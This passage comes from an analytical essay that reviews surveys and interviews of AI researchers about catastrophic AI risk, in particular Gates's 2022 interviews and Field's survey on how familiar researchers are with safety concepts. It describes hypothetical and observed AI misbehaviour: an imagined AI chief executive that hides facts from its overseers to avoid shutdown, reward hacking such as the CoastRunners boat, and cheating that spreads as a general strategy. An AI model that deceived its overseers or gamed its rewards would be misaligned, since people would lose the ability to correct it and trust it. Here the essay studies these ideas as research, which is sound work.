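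*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts gave forecasts and also said which risks concerned them most. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. On average, they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as now. But no risk was among the top three concerns of more than about 27% of the panel.

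This is partly because each expert could choose only three of the 24 risks, so the average risk could be a top concern for only one expert in eight. The threshold for catastrophe was also far below extinction, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The panel was not a sample of machine-learning authors, so its answers are better evidence of the format's effect than of those authors' views.

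### Belief in AGI, gender and employer

O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it or mentioning a date. Among respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to be most worried about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%), and less likely to be most worried about hype (2% compared with 10%).

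The 5% and the 1% probably refer to existential risk alone, which is consistent with that code covering 3.4% of all answers. If they also included alignment, about 18% of the people who were neutral on AGI would have had to name one or the other to reach the combined total of up to 7.4%.

The difference makes sense, because the safety argument starts from the claim that people will build such capable AI, and someone who rejects that claim has little reason to worry about the rest. But disbelief in AGI can explain only a small part of the low ranking, since about 95% of those who believe in AGI also named something else. The believers were also much more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible, so accepting the first claim apparently goes with more enthusiasm as well as more fear.

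The clearest gender difference was on bias, which 8% of women and 4% of men named. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They also named hype more often (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), and almost none of them mentioned the environment. With 51 codes and five characteristics, a few gaps of two percentage points will appear by chance, so the one for jobs means little. The gap for hype is larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

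Karanam found about 3% on existential risk in both industry and academia, so neither this survey nor AI Impacts' shows company researchers playing down the danger. However, more than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked at universities, and the paper doesn't single out the few companies that build the most advanced systems.

### Do researchers see AI as a "normal technology"?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may well transform society, but over decades, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools, and they think people can stay in control throughout. They therefore see accidents, misuse and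 inequality as the dangers to prepare for, and a machine takeover as a distraction.

Many of the answers fit this view. About a quarter concerned what people do with AI, and one respondent said they feared profit-hungry companies and armies with fairly stupid AI, not a rogue superintelligence. Another wrote that AI is "just a software".

However, 51% of the researchers called AGI inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Most of them could still think of AI as a technology like any other, since someone who expects AGI in 2150 can treat today's systems as ordinary tools. The question didn't distinguish that person from a colleague who expects AGI in 2030.

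A fear of misuse is also compatible with either view. A researcher who imagines terrorists designing a virus with AI thinks AI is dangerously powerful, but the coders would put her answer in the same category, malicious use, as a complaint about spam. Karanam notes that few of those who named misuse gave specific cases. The answers therefore show that researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about AI itself, but not what they expect AI to become. AI Impacts has better evidence for the "normal technology" reading, because its respondents doubted that future AI systems would seek power.

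The paper also links its results to the certainty trough, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's finding that committed users of a technology are more certain about it than the people who produce the knowledge behind it. But the paper's ranking of worries doesn't measure how certain people are about the technology.

O'Donovan and colleagues take a side in this dispute. They present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks", and they object to AI Impacts' method because it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The objection is fair, given the inconsistent forecasts in Grace's survey. But readers who are wary of AI Impacts because safety funders paid for its survey have as much reason to be wary of this team, which believes public debate about AI exaggerates extreme threats and set out to test whether that debate represents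 researchers' opinions.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) suggests another reason why researchers may expect AGI without worrying much about it. Two thirds of its 475 respondents were academics and a fifth were students. O'Donovan and colleagues quote its findings that, of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

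The report's panel of researchers gave some reasons for doubt. As The Decoder summarises them, current systems plan badly over long periods, can't keep learning and have no proper memory of events. A researcher who agrees can think that AGI is inevitable but needs an invention nobody has made yet. This view is a reason not to hurry, but it doesn't answer the argument that AGI would be dangerous when it comes.

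Respondents could skip whole topics (only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example), so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. They answered by early 2025, and the rapid progress since then may have changed their minds.

### Large benefits and large risks

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. According to Tech Brew, the 87% consists of 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw about as many of each, while another 9% saw more risks. People in the second group may think that both are small or that both are enormous. The optimists may still have considered the risks important. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that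 researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks of AI than the benefits.

A survey by Luye Bao separates AI researchers who expect both benefits and harms from those who expect little of either. For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) emailed 29,655 people at American institutions who had written AI papers and got 2,352 usable replies, a rate of 8%. The survey ran in the spring of 2022. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring certain benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and certain harms, such as greater inequality and threats to personal liberty. Bao then used a statistical method to group respondents with similar patterns of ratings. The largest group (41%) was ambivalent, rating both benefits and harms as likely. Another 23% expected mainly benefits and 21% mainly harms.

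In 2025, Bao and two colleagues published a journal article on the subject, apparently using the same survey. O'Donovan and colleagues quote it as finding that 40.9% of scientists were ambivalent, compared with 21.2% of the public, and that only 9.5% of scientists were sceptical. That share of sceptics is less than half the earlier figure, probably because Bao's team grouped the answers differently. The finding that many scientists were ambivalent is therefore more reliable than the sizes of the other groups.

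Bao's list of harms did not include extinction or loss of control, so a scientist could be ambivalent in this sense without ever having heard the safety argument. Her study is more useful for what it suggests about why scientists disagree. Values, including political ideology and deference to scientific authority, explained 4.6% of the variation in how risky scientists thought AI was, and attention to the news explained another 3.5%. Field of research and experience working with other disciplines added only 0.7%. All the factors together explained about a tenth of the variation.

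Discipline would probably matter more if scientists learned their view of AI risk from it. But Bao counted only what professional factors explained after the other factors had been accounted for, and she compared very broad fields, such as computer science and the life sciences. Her study can't show whether AI alignment researchers see more danger than computer vision researchers do.

### What language researchers thought of AGI and of one another

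For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), a field that aims to get computers to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The analysis covers 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

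The sample is weaker than those of AI Impacts and UCL because the team mostly advertised the survey openly instead of drawing names from a list. More than a third of respondents had heard about it on Twitter. Only 3% of respondents were in China, and 58% were Americans, who make up only 35% of the members of the field's main association.

Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field, and 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

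"Plausible" can mean anything from 1% upwards, so the 36% can't be compared directly with any probability in AI Impacts' surveys. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed to something milder. Others disliked the suggestion that machines make decisions.

As in Bao's survey, many respondents were both hopeful and worried. A large majority expected NLP research to do good on balance, but 32% of that group found such a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who disagreed that it would do good.

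Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than other respondents to find a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because AI has already harmed them disproportionately. If so, awareness of present harms can increase worry about future ones, though critics of the safety community often describe the two concerns as competing.

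The team also found a cluster of opinions in which belief in a possible catastrophe went with doubts about the scientific quality of NLP research. The cluster was weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. But it suggests that some people fear AI because they expect it to become very powerful, as the believers in AGI in the UCL survey do, while others fear it because they distrust the people and methods behind it.

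The survey also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, and they were often wrong. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They also underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many thought that the field did good. People who were "completely confident" in their guesses did slightly worse than the rest.

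Such mistakes can affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks reviewers won't value it. On AGI, however, researchers' guesses about their colleagues' opinions were divided in much the same way as the opinions themselves, so NLP researchers already knew in 2022 that about half of their colleagues took the subject seriously. If many had been privately concerned and had each believed they were alone, the survey would have shown far more concern than they expected.

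## Interviews in which machine-learning researchers answered the arguments

In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, explained the safety argument to 97 AI researchers, listened to their objections and answered them. The surveys described so far recorded researchers' forecasts and worries but included no such exchange. The interviews took place nine months before ChatGPT's release, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, so they are evidence of what researchers believed then, not now.

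### How Gates ran the interviews

In a talk on the interim results, Gates (2022) describes recruiting 92 of the interviewees by emailing strangers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The email did not mention risks from advanced AI, because Gates didn't want to attract people who already cared about them. The other five interviewees came through recommendations and had thought about alignment far more than most.

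*Interviews*, the project's web page, describes the 92 as a random selection. But people who volunteer after being emailed at random aren't a random sample, and a video call of 40 to 60 minutes takes much more of their time than a 16-minute survey. The people who agreed were mostly young, with a median age of about 30. Of the 97, 87 were men and 38 were doctoral students, and 57 worked in the United States compared with four in China.

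Gates began by asking what excited and worried the researcher about AI, and what the world might look like in fifty years or more. Three core questions followed, usually in the same order:

1. When, if ever, will AI be general enough to do the job of a chief executive?
2. Is it true that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
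3. Is it true that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous?

The interviews used the imaginary chief executive as the example throughout. In the second question, its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects, but struggle to express those wishes in mathematics. In the third, it notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. They approve its plans based on a one-page memo, so it leaves out facts that might lead them to reject a plan.

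When a researcher objected, Gates often argued back. The interviews are a good source of objections, but the percentages are unreliable because some people may have agreed out of politeness or because they had run out of replies. The labelling was also rough. One colleague assigned most of the labels and Gates corrected some, but nobody checked them all. Readers can check some of this in the anonymised transcripts that 83 interviewees let Gates share.

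### How many accepted the two arguments

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid. For the incentive argument, the figure was 55 of 91 (60%).

However, the team counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation, even if they also called it invalid. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. That leaves at most 37 people, or 39%, who accepted the argument and never rejected it. The same calculation for the incentive argument gives at most 44%. Some of the people who said both presumably changed their minds during the call. Others may have accepted only half of the question, for example agreeing that AI will miss its designers' intentions but denying that this is dangerous.

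Fewer people accepted both arguments. Among the 68 academics who gave an answer on each, 44% did.

In the talk, Gates remembers researchers as much less willing to accept the incentive argument than the alignment argument. The final counts show no such difference, perhaps because the generous counting rule hid their reluctance. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey were also doubtful about power-seeking, but they were forecasting what particular systems would do by a certain date. Gates's interviewees were instead judging an argument they had just heard explained.

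Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates notes that those who had couldn't necessarily define it. Thirty of the people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard the term. Based on the totals, about 53% of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with about 64% of those who had heard it. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the gap.

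This result is only weak evidence against the theory that researchers are sceptical mainly because they don't know the argument. About half of those who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument within minutes of hearing it, and about a third of those who knew the term did not accept it. The evidence is weak because a person can know the word "alignment" without knowing the argument.

Belief in AGI was more closely related to acceptance of the arguments. At some point in their interviews, 73 of the 97 researchers said that AGI would arrive, and 30 said that it never would. Those 30 most often said that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Others among them thought that machines would lack creativity or need a body, or that people would first have to understand the brain completely. In the same interview, nine of the 30 also estimated when AGI might arrive, so some of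 them had not settled on "never."

Gates, in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concludes that expecting AGI is almost necessary for worrying about it but far from sufficient, since many who expected AGI rejected at least one of the two arguments. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). But Gates looked through dozens of graphs and correlations without correcting for their number, and considers the comparisons between subfields too chaotic to trust.

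### The commonest objections and the replies to them

Many interviewees expected engineers to solve alignment as a normal part of developing AI, because an assistant that misunderstands its instructions is a bad product and companies have an incentive to fix it. Gates found this view puzzling, and replied that it depends on who builds the systems and what they are trying to achieve. Other safety writers add that there may not be enough time. Anthropic is one of the companies this view relies on to solve the problem, but a post on its alignment blog says researchers are unlikely to understand alignment adequately before they need to, and even less likely to know whether they have succeeded.

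A newer version of the objection is that developers can build an AI that excels at research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy AGI. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects this plan, partly because there may be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do the research and AI that has to be safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful that early, trustworthy systems could help. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds Yudkowsky's case for a probability above 98% unconvincing. So safety writers themselves disagree about how much of the alignment problem normal development will solve. The answer depends largely on whether serious failures appear early enough for people to correct them.

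Other researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. People want different things, and some of them run countries, yet society still functions. By this argument, misaligned AI would be no worse than the misaligned people we already live with. Gates replied that most humans have little power compared with a very general AI, and that people are similar in biology and culture while an AI's values could be alien. The point about alien values looks weaker now, because language models learn from human writing and often behave like people. The point about power still holds, but only for someone who already believes that AI will become that powerful.

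Another common answer was that engineers test a system before they release it, so they would notice a dangerous one and add safeguards. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the most important test is impossible. Developers must align a system before it is able to kill them, and the alignment must still hold once it is able to. They can't safely create that second situation to see what happens.

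Every machine eventually meets conditions that its makers didn't test, and most keep working. The reply therefore needs a further reason to expect this particular change to be dangerous. Safety writers suggest that a system with bad goals would have a motive to behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. But that reason comes from the incentive argument, so a researcher who rejects that argument can consistently go on trusting tests.

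Some interviewees said that nobody would give an AI an objective that led to such behaviour. Gates gave the counterexample of a boat in the racing game *CoastRunners*. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonuses that kept reappearing. A few interviewees answered the incentive argument by proposing not to tell the AI that people could switch it off. Gates thought that a system able to run a company would work that out for itself.

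Others expected humans or other AIs to oversee AI systems. Gates would welcome good oversight but doubts that putting a person in charge of an AI's decisions is enough, since the AI might outthink and deceive that person. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that developers can correct a system and try again when a person can read a record of what it did and tell whether it was wrong. When the system is smarter than the reader, its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to notice, so developers wouldn't know what to correct. Researchers don't yet know whether weaker AIs can reliably check stronger ones.

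Finally, some researchers thought that perfect alignment was unnecessary. Safety writers often answer that a powerful optimiser magnifies small errors, so leaving out one thing people value could ruin everything else. *But exactly how complex and fragile* doubts this. A face built from a written description that left out the nostrils would be badly wrong, but a system that has learned from many pictures will usually produce something very like a face. Values learned from examples may be approximately right in the same way. The post accepts that imperfect alignment would be a big problem if an AI took over the world suddenly. Someone who expects gradual change, with many systems and many chances to adjust them, can therefore tolerate much larger errors than someone who expects one system to take control.

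Seventeen people called misuse a bigger problem than misaligned AGI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. These objections don't dispute any step of the argument, so these interviewees might have accepted both arguments and still worked on something else. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, which may have put nuclear war on people's minds.

### Did the conversations change anything?

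In July 2022 Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

Gates did not ask in which direction the beliefs had moved, so the first figure is not necessarily a success for the safety argument. Of those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, which means that about 60% of the others did. Some of these others may have accepted the argument later, but a sceptic who found better reasons for scepticism would also have answered yes.

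Stated interest in alignment work was a poor predictor of action. Thirteen people said in the interview that they might work on alignment, mostly if they could learn more or find a specific question that suited their skills, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The twelve people who did report doing something new had all either declined to work on alignment or given no answer. Gates tended not to ask sceptics whether they would work on alignment, to avoid annoying them, so the thirteen can't be used to estimate the share of all researchers who might.

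Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit organisation that held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 and then closed for lack of money. The calls, which averaged 37 minutes, were recruitment rather than interviews, as they introduced catastrophic risks from AI and suggested ways into safety research. Of the 52% who gave feedback immediately afterwards, 78% said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If none of those who didn't give feedback would have said the same, the share falls to about 41% of everyone called.

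These figures are weak evidence about ordinary researchers. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, and Arkose explained in an earlier appeal for funds that it had ranked its contacts by how likely they were to be interested. The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% as Arkose worked down the list, though a change of director and time zone may also have contributed. By the time of that appeal, only twelve people had answered its six-month questionnaire, five of whom had applied for new jobs because of the call.

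*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth.

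In 2022 many of Gates's interviewees had not thought about AI fifty years ahead. Field and colleagues did their interviews three years later, but they chose prominent people and asked about a different danger, so the two studies are weak evidence of a large change in opinion. Someone can also fear automated research for reasons unrelated to misaligned goals, such as the power it would give to one company.

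### Which safety texts researchers liked

Gates and a colleague also ran a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, with randomly chosen authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 28 people read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

"More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first. Gates's own talk ranked second, followed by an essay that Sam Bowman wrote for his fellow language researchers. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last, and a recorded talk by Carlsmith, whose six premises opened the discussion of the core argument, ranked last. The bottom two are both favourites among effective altruists.

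The study concludes that researchers preferred technical texts written by and for machine-learning researchers, and disliked philosophical ones. Their comments were consistent with this, as they asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted experimental evidence, and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

With only eight texts, though, many explanations fit the ranking. Everyone read them in the same order, with Steinhardt before Carlsmith, and could see who had written each one. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, and the participants were still waiting for Gates to pay them. The gap between the top two could be chance (average liking was 5.7 and 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2). The rule about authors also has exceptions, since Gates is not an AI researcher and came second, while Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, came sixth.

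The texts also made different claims. In the discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on LessWrong, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction. Researchers may have preferred his posts because they contained less to disagree with. Gates's talk is some evidence against this, since it makes the case for existential risk at length and still did well. But nobody asked the participants whether a text had changed their minds, so the study can't show which one was most persuasive. One reader proposed swapping the authors' names at random, which would at least separate the effect of a famous name from that of the text.

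### Is the disagreement a failure of communication?

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the study seemed to presuppose that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work, whereas many of the participants apparently knew the basic ideas and did not believe them. The reader found it suspicious that effective altruists gave such people so little intellectual credit. Another reader, on LessWrong, worried about safety writers choosing arguments because they are persuasive rather than because they are true.

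Gates answered the first reader by pointing to the interviews, and added that the two groups probably have different goals. Even if the risk is high, it may be rational for a researcher thinking of her own interests to keep working on AI. That may well be true of some people, but this explanation leaves out the possibility that the sceptics are right about the risk.

The criticism applies well to the study of texts, which was meant to find out what to send to researchers. A researcher who calls a text "speculative" may be making a substantive objection rather than expressing a taste. A physicist whose colleague rejected a paper as speculative would look for better evidence before trying to improve the writing.

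This criticism is less fair to the interviews, because Gates wrote down the researchers' objections, published the transcripts and conceded some points. But the team asked only the researchers whether they had changed their minds. If the study had treated the disagreement as open, it would also have recorded whether the researchers changed the interviewer's mind, and about what.

### Distrust of arguments without direct evidence

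Some researchers distrust the kind of reasoning in these arguments more than any particular step. One reason interviewees gave for not wanting to work on alignment was that they would first need to see examples of the danger in current systems. On this view, a series of plausible steps about machines that nobody has built can't support a strong conclusion, even if the faulty step is hard to find.

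This attitude would help explain why so many researchers give extinction a 5% or 10% chance in a survey and then go back to work as usual. They may not hold any such probability between surveys, because they never considered the possibility a serious hypothesis. Their training may encourage this. In the talk, Gates repeats what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the "bitter lesson" of AI, that general methods using more computing power have beaten systems built on careful human knowledge. Researchers who have watched this happen have some reason to wait for experimental results.

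An essay on the blog Cold Takes replies with a deliberately extreme comparison. Aliens with primitive technology learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and wonder whether the humans will conquer them. They would learn very little from experiments on mice, and would do better to reason from general principles. The essay accepts that experiments on small AI models are more informative than that, but gives the comparison more weight than most machine-learning researchers seem to.

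The sceptics also have sympathisers in the safety community. Some of the safety experts McLean interviewed said that too much theoretical argument was one of their movement's mistakes. Gates sympathised with interviewees who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Someone who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing about deep learning and could hardly have made progress. Gates thought this was a good reason to wait if AGI is 300 years away, but not if it might be ten or twenty.

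Gates also conceded that nothing like the incentives in the third question had appeared in the systems of 2022. Since then the evidence has changed most for the alignment argument. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) calls reward hacking the first observed kind of misalignment that could be seriously dangerous, and distinguishes two forms. In the older form, familiar from Atari games, a system stumbles on an unusual sequence of moves that scores well. In the newer form, it learns to cheat as a general strategy, which works in many situations because cheating earns the highest reward. A system that has learned to work honestly may therefore start cheating if training continues.

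A researcher who asked in 2022 for a more serious example than a boat going in circles now has one, and the objection that "objectives will not be designed that way" is much harder to defend. The objection about normal development is stronger, since companies can see reward hacking and want to eliminate it.

The incentive argument needs a different kind of evidence. An agent that gets round a safeguard because it blocks a shortcut shows the predicted behaviour on a small scale, but it doesn't follow that the agent would try to gain lasting power. Thorstad, a philosopher, still held in 2026 that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish what the argument needs. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none, a conclusion that *Superintelligence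 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still quotes.

Direct evidence of the final step, in which people permanently lose control, could only come too late to be useful, so no warning could satisfy a researcher who requires it before worrying. But she can reasonably ask for evidence on the earlier steps, such as whether systems that cheat on tasks also resist correction, and whether they do so more as they become more capable.

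## A survey testing whether familiarity goes with concern

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about existential risk, and concluded that some sceptics may not know the safety literature. The main evidence is that the people who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried. But this correlation is weak, and about seven safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of it.

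### What Field asked

Field's 111 respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". They also rated nine statements about AI, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field took these statements from 42 of Gates's interviews, using the language model Claude to pick out the interviewees' main objections. Each respondent then spent less than five minutes reading a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

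Of the safety concepts, the alignment problem and instrumental convergence belong to the core argument, but scalable oversight and coherent extrapolated volition do not. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser, better informed and had longer to think. A researcher could understand and answer the whole case for existential risk without having heard of either term.

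### How many researchers knew the concepts

| Share who had never heard of the concept or only heard of it | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
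| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the concept "well" or "a fair amount", about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher because some of the 63% had too, though the paper doesn't report how many.

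The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), a short audio episode on AI policy, repeats the error, saying that only 21% "had ever heard" of the idea. Field makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, writing that 8% had heard of it when 23% knew at least a little about it.

Even the correct figures measure knowledge of a term, and people can know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what anyone training a neural network in the usual way does. Yet 43% of these experts hardly knew the term, if at all. Something similar probably happened with instrumental convergence, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means, while 63% were unfamiliar with the term. Those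 figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have accepted more or less the idea while being unfamiliar with the term.

Field is still right that respondents knew the safety terms less well. Both lists range from widely known terms to specialised ones, and the gap appears at every level. A third of respondents were unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the best-known idea in AI safety.

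### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field found that people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who held the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, thought that advanced systems will develop drives of their own, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and that future AI is more like a species than like software.

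The table gives the average answers from before the reading. The statements on which safety researchers and academics differed most come first.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, all respondents | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off badly behaved AIs | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
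| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
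| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

These clusters are groups of opinions, so they don't show that researchers fall into two camps. Field linked two statements whenever their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, which is a low bar. On four of the five statements that define the two views, the average academic was close to the neutral answer of 3. The spread of the answers suggests that these averages didn't come from two opposed halves cancelling out. If half of the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 2. For these nine statements it was between 1.03 and 1.32.

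The exception is the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% agreed with. The average response was well above neutral in all three groups. Many people who lean towards the tool view must therefore think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People in industry disagreed slightly more strongly than the safety researchers did that safety work wastes time, but both groups were so small that the difference means little.

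Academics and safety researchers were far apart on whether the risks are overstated, whether people can turn AI off and whether AGI is near enough to matter. But they gave similar answers on whether AI will develop self-preservation drives, even though 70% of the academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If unfamiliarity with that concept were the main reason for the academics' scepticism, the gap should have been largest on that question. The wording may have narrowed the gap, since respondents had to say whether such drives would emerge "spontaneously". A safety researcher who thinks that self-preservation follows from having a goal might not call it spontaneous.

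Field also asked when people should build AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AI off, and those who never wanted it gave 1.8. This link between preferred timing and concern was among the strongest in the data, but it is weak evidence about causes. Trusting the off switch gives people less reason to wait, but eagerness for AGI could also motivate that trust. The question was also about when people *want* AGI, so it doesn't test whether they worry more when they *expect* it sooner. The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about comes closer to testing this. Answers to it were strongly associated with the other beliefs, which fits the theory that expected timing matters.

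### How much unfamiliarity could explain

The correlation between how well respondents said they knew instrumental convergence and how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so those who reported knowing the concept better tended to agree slightly less. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that is linearly associated with the other, here about 5%.

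Something other than knowledge may explain even this 5%. If familiarity did cause all of it, each step up the familiarity scale would lower agreement that the risks are overstated by about a fifth of a point. If a typical academic went from having only heard of instrumental convergence to knowing it well, three steps up the scale, her agreement would fall by about 0.6 points. Academics and safety researchers are 1.7 points apart, so teaching her the concept would close little more than a third of the gap.

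Someone who favours the unfamiliarity explanation can fairly object that the questions were crude. People judge their own knowledge badly, and a single rating on a five-point scale captures an opinion only roughly. This noise makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If 40% of the variation in each answer were noise, the true correlation would be about −0.38 and account for about 15% of the variation, which would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The estimate is also imprecise because the survey covered only around 100 people. With a sample that size, a measured correlation of −0.23 is compatible with a true one anywhere from just below zero to about −0.4.

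Field had 36 correlations to choose from, one for each pairing of four safety concepts with nine statements. About two of them would look statistically significant by chance if familiarity had no connection with any of the beliefs.

Field cites the 77% of respondents who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks as further support for the unfamiliarity explanation, but this figure fits the explanation poorly. If 77% agreed and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, at least 40% of the sample must have agreed without knowing the concept.

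A sceptic could also use the same reasoning to argue the opposite. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. If sceptics doubt the danger because they don't know alignment, a lack of machine-learning knowledge might explain why others fear it. Few people in AI safety would accept that explanation from a survey of 111 people, and the survey is no better evidence that sceptics doubt the danger because they don't know alignment.

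Respondents' comments suggest that some sceptics are informed and others aren't. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in the movies. Safety writers don't argue that, so this person may have rejected a caricature. Another wrote that intelligence and autonomy are independent, and that today's language models have broad understanding but no motivations or objectives. That is a real objection to the claim that capable systems will seek power, and explaining the term "instrumental convergence" wouldn't answer it.

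### Seven safety researchers

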